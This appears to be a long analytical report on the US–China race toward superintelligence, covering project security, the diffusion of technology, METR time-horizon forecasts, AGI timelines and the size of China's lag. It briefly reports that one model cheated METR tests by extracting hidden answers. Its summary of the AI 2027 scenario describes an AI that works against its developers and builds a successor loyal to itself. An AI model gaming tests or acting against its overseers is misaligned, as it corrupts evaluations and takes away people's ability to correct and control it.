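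Researchers at RAND have proposed relying less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommended mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, wanted the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Their approach conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. If a country with superintelligence could overwhelm all its rivals, they would see a resilient project as an attempt at domination that they couldn't stop. If its advantage were smaller, resilience would give both sides less reason to panic.

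### Keeping a national project secure

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, examined whether the United States could protect a superintelligence project. They covered the physical security of data centres, their power supply, the origins of their hardware and software, the staff and the chain of command. They warned that a cheap attack could put a data centre out of action for months, and that many critical parts come from China. They also looked at side channels, such as stray signals that a spy can use to work out what a computer is doing. The published version is redacted, so outsiders can't check all the evidence.

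Harris and Harris's findings bear on the premise that a lead gives a country time, because a country has little time to spare once a rival steals its best model, however much it spent to get ahead. They also considered how to control the AI itself, since guards and locked doors offer limited protection against a system already inside the facility.

One reply is that China could steal from OpenAI or Google as easily as from a national project, so poor security isn't a reason to leave superintelligence to private companies. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to take over partly because he thought only it could keep spies out. The case for a takeover therefore depends heavily on how quickly the government could do that. Suppose the United States is a year ahead and gives up a tenth of its speed for two years in return for better security. It loses about two and a half months of its lead, which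 is worthwhile if the chance of losing the whole lead to theft falls by more than about 20 percentage points. But if proper security requires new data centres with no Chinese parts, construction alone could take longer than the lead lasts.

Katzke and Futerman point out that tighter security also creates problems. Isolated sites and constant surveillance might put off talented researchers, and gathering the work in a few places makes it easier to bomb. They describe a dilemma in which China keeps pace if it can steal from the project and may attack if it can't. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly advise governments not to protect AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Partial security might avoid both outcomes if China learned enough to stay calm but not enough to catch up, though it is hard to see how anyone would aim for that deliberately.

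Others have tried to design a safer national project instead of arguing against one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes four priorities and seven safety features for a programme under direct government control. Such plans would answer part of Gladstone's concern if a government in a hurry accepted the delays they bring.

### Does inventing it first matter?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questioned the assumption that the inventor of a technology gains the most from it. Ding (2024) argued in *The Innovation Fallacy* that invention matters less than diffusion, meaning how widely a country's businesses and workers adopt the technology. His main evidence comes from two industrial revolutions.

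Ding sides with economic historians who attribute Britain's rise between about 1780 and 1840 more to the use of iron machinery across the whole economy than to cotton industry inventions such as the spinning jenny, which many accounts credit. Britain's rivals were better at training elite scientists and engineers, but Britain had mechanics' institutes and similar bodies that taught practical skills to many more people.

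The United States overtook Britain between about 1870 and 1914, although it didn't make the world's most sophisticated machinery. It used machine tools in almost every branch of industry, and by 1907 its factories had more than twice as much machine power per worker as British or German ones. Technical colleges had trained many mechanical engineers, and common standards for parts such as screw threads made machines easier to use everywhere.

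Ding thought the United States was well placed to do the same with AI. China ranked 83rd on an index of access to information technology, 67 places behind the United States. It had 29 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 in the United States. He wanted Washington to spend more on community colleges and on helping smaller firms adopt AI, and he expected attempts to cut China off from the technology to fail.

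Ding's argument challenges the premise that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that it mainly concerned economic growth and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security (Ding 2023). He told ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China and technology, that he concentrates on economic power because a country can convert it into military strength. That conversion takes time, though, and Aschenbrenner fears that one country could win before its rival can respond.

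Ding expected AI to spread over decades. Neither the spinning jenny nor the machine tool could invent its own successor, so we can't learn from his cases what happens if AI automates research. Automation could also speed up diffusion. Britain and the United States needed thousands of trained people to adapt machines to each industry, and a sufficiently capable AI could do much of that work. A country's success would then depend less on how many of its universities can train AI engineers and more on how many chips it has to run the AI.

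But manufacturing also slows a new technology down. Suppose automated researchers do ten years' worth of weapons design in one year, while factories still take two years to build. A country six months ahead would have designs five years more advanced than its rival's, but for two years neither side would have any of the new weapons. Ding's argument holds fairly well for drones, missile interceptors and anything else that armies need in large numbers. It is weakest for hacking, because a cyberweapon needs no new factory and one team can use it before the rest of the economy has changed. A decisive advantage within months would probably have to come from software, or from AI that also builds factories much faster than people can.

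Katzke and Futerman use the same historical argument to support their own. They think that if AI spreads gradually, a country can stay competitive without being at the frontier, and nobody gets a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner's supporters therefore can't defend their military premise by saying that AI will spread like electricity. The premise requires a fast takeoff, which brings the danger of losing control of AI.

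### A race that talk could start

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had co-written the 2018 warning about race rhetoric, argued that the story of the United States and China racing to superintelligence was largely untrue, but that repeating it could make it come true. He challenged the premise that China can compete, specifically its unstated assumption that China is trying to.

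The trust dilemma shows how this could happen. In the version where holding back alone has a payoff of −30, a government holds back only if it sees more than a 79% chance that its rival will too. An American government that puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 85% doesn't race. If alarming speeches then lower its estimate to 70%, it starts a crash programme. Chinese officials see the programme, lower their own estimate of American restraint and start one as well. The Chinese programme then seems to confirm the speeches, even though they were wrong when politicians gave them.

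With Katzke and Futerman's original payoffs, the same speeches would have changed nothing, because 70% is still far above 11%. Rhetoric is most dangerous when governments already think that being left behind would be catastrophic, the belief Aschenbrenner wanted to spread.

He could reply that he expected China to start racing later, so the lack of a Chinese superintelligence project in 2025 doesn't refute him. A government that waits for proof could also lose months it can't recover. The physicists who warned Roosevelt about a German bomb in 1939 turned out to be wrong about Germany's efforts, but they had good reason to act.

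By the time their warning reached Roosevelt, however, Germany had already started a world war, and he could keep the American project largely secret from the Germans. A public American race for superintelligence would give China's leaders the evidence that Aschenbrenner expected to make them take the technology seriously. Better security at AI companies and closer study of Chinese data centres would offer some protection if Aschenbrenner is right, and would be much less likely to provoke a race if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right. How much more would be justified depends largely on what China is trying to build.

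## Forecasts from January 2025 to October 2026

Most of the 2025 objections to a race did not address Aschenbrenner's dates, although the case for an emergency programme depends on them. He had translated computing power into ability by comparing AI models with schoolchildren and people with PhDs. In March 2025 METR, the evaluation group whose GPT-4 tests he had cited, published a measure based on how long people take to do the tasks that models can complete. The best-known forecasts of early AGI have since relied on it, and many of the sceptics' arguments are about what it leaves out.

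### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take a person a few seconds. Converting data from one format to another took people 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies took eight hours.

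To time most of the tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and paid them bonuses for finishing quickly. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where nobody had finished a task under test conditions, a researcher estimated its length. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to its record of passes and failures:

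chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that fit the record best, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR (2026) put it at 11 hours 59 minutes. With *h* at 12 hours and *β* at 0.6, which roughly matches that model, the formula gives these chances:

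| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 167 hours | 17% |

A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours, though models usually finish much faster than people do. The success rate varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always passed a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

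Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) expanded the task set to 228 tasks in January 2026 and found nearly the same long-run doubling time, but only 89 days for models released since 2024. METR's corrections and later models have since led other forecasters to use a doubling time of about four months for the recent trend.

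### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

METR needs plenty of tasks that a model fails to find the task length at which it fails half the time. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR has few tasks left for measuring how much further the model's ability extends.

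Opus 4.6 was already close to that limit. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 95% confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. The central estimate also depends on choices that METR could reasonably have made differently. If METR had used only its private tasks, the horizon would have been 7 hours 11 minutes. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have dropped to nine hours, even though it would have performed better. This is because failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

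METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, to its chart in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later sometimes cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests, for example to extract hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated a horizon of about 11 hours if it counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, but considered none of these estimates robust. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November METR released a version of the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

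A doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may have exaggerated their progress in those years. But this effect can't explain the rise from one hour to about 12 over the following year.

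### From 12 hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues chose a horizon of 167 working hours, or one month, as a target because a new employee starts to be useful after roughly that long. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a 167-hour one takes about 3.8 doublings. Starting from February 2026, that would take 15 months if horizons double every four months and 27 months if they double every seven.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
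|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, METR's estimate | May 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 5 hours, bottom of METR's range | October 2027 | January 2029 |
| 66 hours, top of METR's range | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| About 1.2 hours, at 80% success | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |

These dates are for software tasks, not AGI, and horizons in other kinds of work can be far shorter. According to a note written for METR (2026), horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. At four months per doubling, closing a gap that size would take another 21 to 27 months. The note put one 2025 model's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

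METR's software tasks are also tidier than most software work. A program scores them automatically, the instructions are complete, and nobody has to negotiate with colleagues. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that tasks like these, timed on a small and unrepresentative sample of people, are almost useless for predicting when AI could replace workers. Kwa and colleagues found that models had improved about as fast on their messier tasks as on their cleaner ones, so this criticism goes too far when applied to the trend. It applies better to the task lengths themselves. When METR gave contractors bugs from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, so a month of a contractor's work may be only a few days of an experienced employee's.

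The extrapolation could also underestimate progress. An AGI that could do every task people can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, and a horizon that doubles at regular intervals never becomes infinite. If AGI is coming, the doublings must speed up at some point. Nobody has much data on when or by how much, and in the AI Futures Project's model of late 2025, changing this assumption moved the forecast date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2050.

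### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland and three others. In the story, OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027 and has a superhuman AI researcher by August and superintelligence by December. Lifland told AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the overall pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's for a superhuman coder was 2030, so 2027 was never the group's shared median.

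The story splits into two endings in October 2027, after OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their best AI is working against them. In one, a committee of officials and executives keeps using the AI because China is only months behind. The AI designs a successor loyal to itself, and in 2030 that successor kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down, shuts the AI off and builds a more transparent one with chips taken over from rival American companies. Humans survive, but a few of them hold enormous power. America gets superintelligence first in both endings, but humans control it only in the second.

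The authors backed the story with calculations, one of which extended METR's trend. In one version each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes 4.5 months and the starting point is 15 minutes, the longest 80% horizon METR had measured by March 2025:

| Horizon to reach | Months if doublings stay at 4.5 months | Months if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 42 | 28 |
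| Ten working years | 73 | 37 |
| Infinite | Never | 45 |

A critic writing as titotal objected in June 2025 that such a curve reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it starts. With these numbers, lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 seconds delays the ten-year horizon by less than four months. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last, which few data support. Lifland had already chosen a later date than his model's, December 2028, to allow for mistakes of this kind.

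The group's forecasts then moved later. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was 2032. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

By April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had reversed direction and were forecasting earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives medians of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. New models had stayed on METR's faster trend, so both men shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from five and a half months to about four. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. That lower requirement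 is his judgement, and METR's data don't settle whether it is right.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again and reduced its reliance on time horizons. Its preferred method now starts from coding uplift, which measures how many times faster a company's software engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. That part would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If uplift were only 1.04, roughly the lowest figure he considered plausible, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

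The evidence for the doubling time is weak. It rests largely on surveys of Anthropic's employees, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the first figure is the median among heavy users and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so they may not be comparable. The forecasters also found that calculations from uplift, time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the same people chose the main inputs to all three calculations by judgement, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

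These August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible. On that assumption, Kokotajlo gave an even chance of an SAR before 2029. In November, he and his colleagues moved that date to 2027.

### Panels and forecasting sites

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. In the survey that opened in April 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%.

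These dates are so late because the two groups disagree about how quickly AI will improve, not because the definition is stricter. The AI Futures Project expects TED-AI much sooner, even though TED-AI has to beat top experts and not just the 90th percentile.

The forecasting site Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who registers one. In late July 2026, its median date for "weakly general AI" was August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters. To qualify, a single system must pass several tests, including a version of the Turing test and the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters. That system must also assemble a complicated model car, so this question includes robotics, which the Forecasting Research Institute's definition mostly leaves out. Even so, Metaculus users expect it well before the institute's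 experts expect AGI. People who choose to forecast AI on a website may be keener on the technology than a recruited panel.

### Why some people expect slower change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguished better methods, useful products and widespread adoption, which people often combine as "AI progress". Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to rearrange their buildings and work around the new machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and organisations need long trials before they trust it. They also think much knowledge has to come from experience in the world, which limits how quickly it can be gained.

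A joint article in November 2025 narrowed the disagreement between *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until something like strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it were deployed soon. They still disagree, mainly about whether strong AGI is close. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories is good evidence against sudden economic change, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen at an AI company that automates its own research, because that company is both the inventor and the customer.

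Evidence from inside the companies would therefore be especially useful. Naam reports some in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*: the 80% success horizon on OpenAI's real internal research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart implies. This is a more direct test than a benchmark, but it covers only four months at one company. Staff may also give the models harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

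Other sceptics think today's systems lack something that more training won't supply. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who left Meta to start his own company, argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model, and that a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that text. He wants to build systems that learn from video and predict the results of actions. In September 2026, according to the French outlet Alliancy, he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

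LeCun also argued that a model producing text word by word must eventually go wrong. If each word has a 0.1% chance of being a fatal mistake, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of avoiding one. The argument assumes that the model can't recover from its mistakes. Of the failures Kwa and colleagues examined, repeating failed actions accounted for 12 of 31 by a version of GPT-4 and 2 of 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. The coffee-making result suggests that LeCun's argument about the physical world has held up better, and that argument matters most for definitions of AGI that include manual work.

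Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks perform badly in situations unlike their training data, and that reliable AI will also need explicit rules and symbols. In late 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI would not manage eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries and writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. When models became better at reasoning by writing and running code, Marcus took this as support for combining neural networks with symbols. He may be right about the method, but that doesn't imply slow progress, because companies have already adopted it.

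Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, because agents couldn't keep learning on the job and were poor at using computers. He sees reliability as the problem, having learned at Tesla that going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. Models still have far to go, since by METR's formula one with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of only about 18 minutes at 90%. Karpathy's working habits have changed more than his forecast. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone within weeks from writing most of his code himself to leaving about 80% of it to agents.

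Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the recent pace of AI progress depends on a gain that companies can't repeat. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he examined reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers. Companies had started with so little of it that they could increase it about a million times while less than doubling the total cost of training. Another increase of that size would multiply the total cost by about a million. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His argument is the easiest of the sceptics' to test, but in October 2026 it was still too early to do so. It would fail if companies, or AI itself, found a cheaper way to train models.

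### The forecasts compared

| Forecaster | Milestone | Condition | Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 167-hour horizon on software tasks | Trend since 2019 continues | March 2025 | Late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Unclear whether it allows for a slowdown | April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Unclear whether it allows for a slowdown | April 2026 | Mid-2030 |
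| Kokotajlo | SAR | As fast as technically feasible | August 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | None | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | None | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Karpathy | AGI, loosely defined | None | October 2025 | About 2035, a rough estimate |
| AI Impacts survey | HLMI | Science continues without major disruption | December 2024 | 2042 |
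| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI | Arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | Arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2050 |

Narayanan, Kapoor, LeCun, Marcus and Ord are missing because their arguments concern how progress will go and can't be reduced to one comparable median.

### How past forecasts have scored

*AI 2027*'s self-assessment in August 2026 estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in its story, up from about 65% in April. The part of the story called "China Wakes Up", in which Beijing merges its AI projects by mid-2026, had not happened. *AI 2027* underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Its story has the largest one earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped.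 Almost everyone underestimated it*.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared forecasts made since late 2024 with what had happened by October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that experts had done somewhat better, and that company leaders were the only group that had been too optimistic, though only slightly.

| Question | Forecast | What happened, by Todd's account |
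|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
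| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | A claimed solution in September 2026, not yet validated |

The misses on mathematics and programming, including Todd's own, are too large to dismiss. But his method may exaggerate how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. In October, he could already count a December forecast as too slow if AI had passed it, but he could not yet count one as too fast, because AI still had two months to reach it. For example, he counts his own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 as within his range, though it may prove much too high.

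He also doesn't use a scoring rule that rewards forecasters for giving accurate probabilities. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges. If those were 80% ranges, a well-calibrated forecaster would do at least that badly about a quarter of the time, even if the questions were unrelated. The questions are closely related, since better reasoning models raise scores in both mathematics and programming, so the five forecasts are more like two or three pieces of evidence.

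Most of the large forecasting errors in Todd's review concern work that a computer can check, where AI has improved fastest. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. His review is therefore good evidence that people underestimated progress on checkable tasks, but much weaker evidence that the panels' dates for AGI are too late.

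Todd suggests a rule that whatever company leaders say will happen in six months will happen in six to 18 months. He fitted the rule to predictions whose outcomes he already knew, and its range is wide. The leaders' boldest prediction, which is not yet due, came in March 2025, when Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%. Applied proportionally to Anthropic's forecast, Todd's rule would place powerful AI between early 2027 and autumn 2030, but he has checked the rule only against much shorter forecasts.

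## How far behind China is, and what it is trying to build

Most of these forecasts are about American companies. If one of them trains an SAR in 2027 or 2028, the value of being first will depend partly on how soon a Chinese company can do the same, and on whether China is trying to build superintelligence.

### The DeepSeek shock

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people decided that China had caught up. R1 reasons step by step before it answers, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek claimed a training cost of about $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions. As 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recounts, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, a record for the American stock market, and Marc Andreessen described R1 as AI's Sputnik moment.

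The $6 million figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it used to make R1. It covers 2.8 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, but not the company's earlier experiments, its staff or the cost of buying its chips.

R1 showed that a Chinese company could quickly reproduce a new kind of model. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, only four months before R1. But in December it had also announced much better results from o1's successor, o3, which it didn't release until April 2025. Anyone who compared only the models available in January 2025 would have thought the two countries were almost level.

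R1 was weaker evidence that export controls had failed. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that controls affect a whole industry more than they affect any one training run. A company with few chips can still use most of them to train one good model, but that leaves fewer for experiments and customers. According to *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Chinese AI researchers and investors who met privately that month also thought that computing power would still matter in the long run and that no company had enough of it.

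### Measuring the gap

The usual way to measure the gap is to find out when an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model. Epoch AI does this across many benchmarks. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

The UK AI Security Institute compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, on cyber tasks. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Most leading Chinese companies publish their weights, so this is close to a comparison between the two countries, but only in one skill. The American and British governments separately assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing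 company Moonshot AI, and put it about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Moonshot had claimed that the model was comparable to the best American ones.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the American lead at only 2.7%, but that is a difference in scores and doesn't convert directly into months. The 2025 edition took its equivalent figure from Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. If the 2.7% is also a gap between Arena ratings of about 1,500, it comes to 40 points. On the site's scale, the chance that the higher-rated model wins a vote is

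1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d* ÷ 400)),

where *d* is the difference in ratings. A difference of 40 points means winning 56% of the votes. But people voting on everyday questions may not notice a difference that decides whether a model can break into a computer network.

Score gaps also depend on how hard the test is, because a test can't measure the difference between the two countries' best models once both score near the maximum. According to Stanford's 2025 figures, reported in Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, the American lead on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. On MMMU, which also requires models to interpret images, it shrank only from 13.5 to 8.1.

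A harder set of tests can make the gap look far wider. In late November 2026, the best American model scored 65 on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model scored 47, or 28% lower. The company had recently changed its method, which slightly hurt Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Rankings can also mislead. Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth between July and mid-September as American companies released newer models, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

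| Measure | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best released models, on many benchmarks | About 7 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute | Chinese open-weight models with closed ones, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| American and British governments | Kimi K3 with American models, on cyber tasks | About 6 months |
| Stanford AI Index, 2026 | Scores of the top models | 2.7% |
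| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | Scores on a combined index | 65 to 47 |

All these comparisons probably understate America's lead, because they leave out models that American companies are using but haven't released. ChinaTalk notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate.

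The size of this error can also change. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equally good one in October. The gap is seven months by release date and nine by completion. If the American company had waited until July to release its model, the gap by release date would have been three months, even though the Chinese company finished no sooner.

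The figures in months also measure how long ago American models were as good as China's are now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, focuses more on how long one country takes to develop what the other has. If American progress has just sped up, China could match the best American model of seven months ago and still need a year to match today's.

Despite these uncertainties, every measure of the gap in months puts China behind. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks many Americans are still reacting to the DeepSeek shock. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and treat unusual successes as typical of the whole industry.

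### What the computing gap implies

ChinaTalk reports that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimated that the American lead would be about 13 months if China couldn't copy American models. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP converted that advantage into months based on how much models have improved with more computing in the past. It then estimated that distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, shortens the lead by about 6.5 months.

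A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so the estimate makes each doubling worth 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(American computing ÷ Chinese computing).

Recovering 6.5 months is therefore worth two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The calculation assumes that the past relationship between computing and ability still holds, and that Chinese companies don't use their chips much better than American ones. The second assumption is reasonable, since companies with more chips can run more experiments and American companies can adopt Chinese methods too. The 16-fold figure matters more, because other comparisons give very different ratios. The last column below shows the formula's result for each ratio.

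| Comparison | Ratio | Lead implied |
|---|---|---|
| Each country's share of the world's high-end AI computing, 74% and 14% | 5 | 8 months |
| Leading AI companies, by IFP's estimate | 16 | 13 months |
| AI computing power that each country manufactures | 50 | 18 months |

The first ratio implies a lead only slightly longer than Epoch's seven months, so distillation would explain little. But national totals include chips that companies use for work other than training the best models. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also starts from a fivefold American advantage and expects a gap of only three to six months, partly because each country divides its chips among many companies. The manufacturing ratio overstates America's advantage in computing power, since China gets much of its computing power from American chips. IFP makes the right comparison, between the companies that train the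 best models, though their computing power is harder to measure than national totals.

80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing by the end of 2027. In 2026, Chinese companies bought more than a million graphics cards that were just below the export limits, and smugglers bring in better ones. Chinese companies get even more computing by renting chips abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it home.

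### How much distillation helps

Distillation saves Chinese companies from repeating expensive work. American developers now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related methods. A company that distils one of their models can start from the successful solutions this training produced. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest one. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

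IFP relied on experiments like this for its 6.5-month estimate. They are an uncertain guide, because DeepSeek was using its own model to teach a weak one and could see all of the teacher's reasoning. A Chinese company trying to catch up with Claude starts with a strong model and often sees only part of Claude's reasoning.

The scale of the copying is clearer than its effect. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, testified to the Senate that early in 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies over five months. But Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* called the effect of the earlier campaigns "very mixed". Developers often use another company's model for routine work such as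 cleaning up data, which doesn't transfer that model's best abilities to their own.

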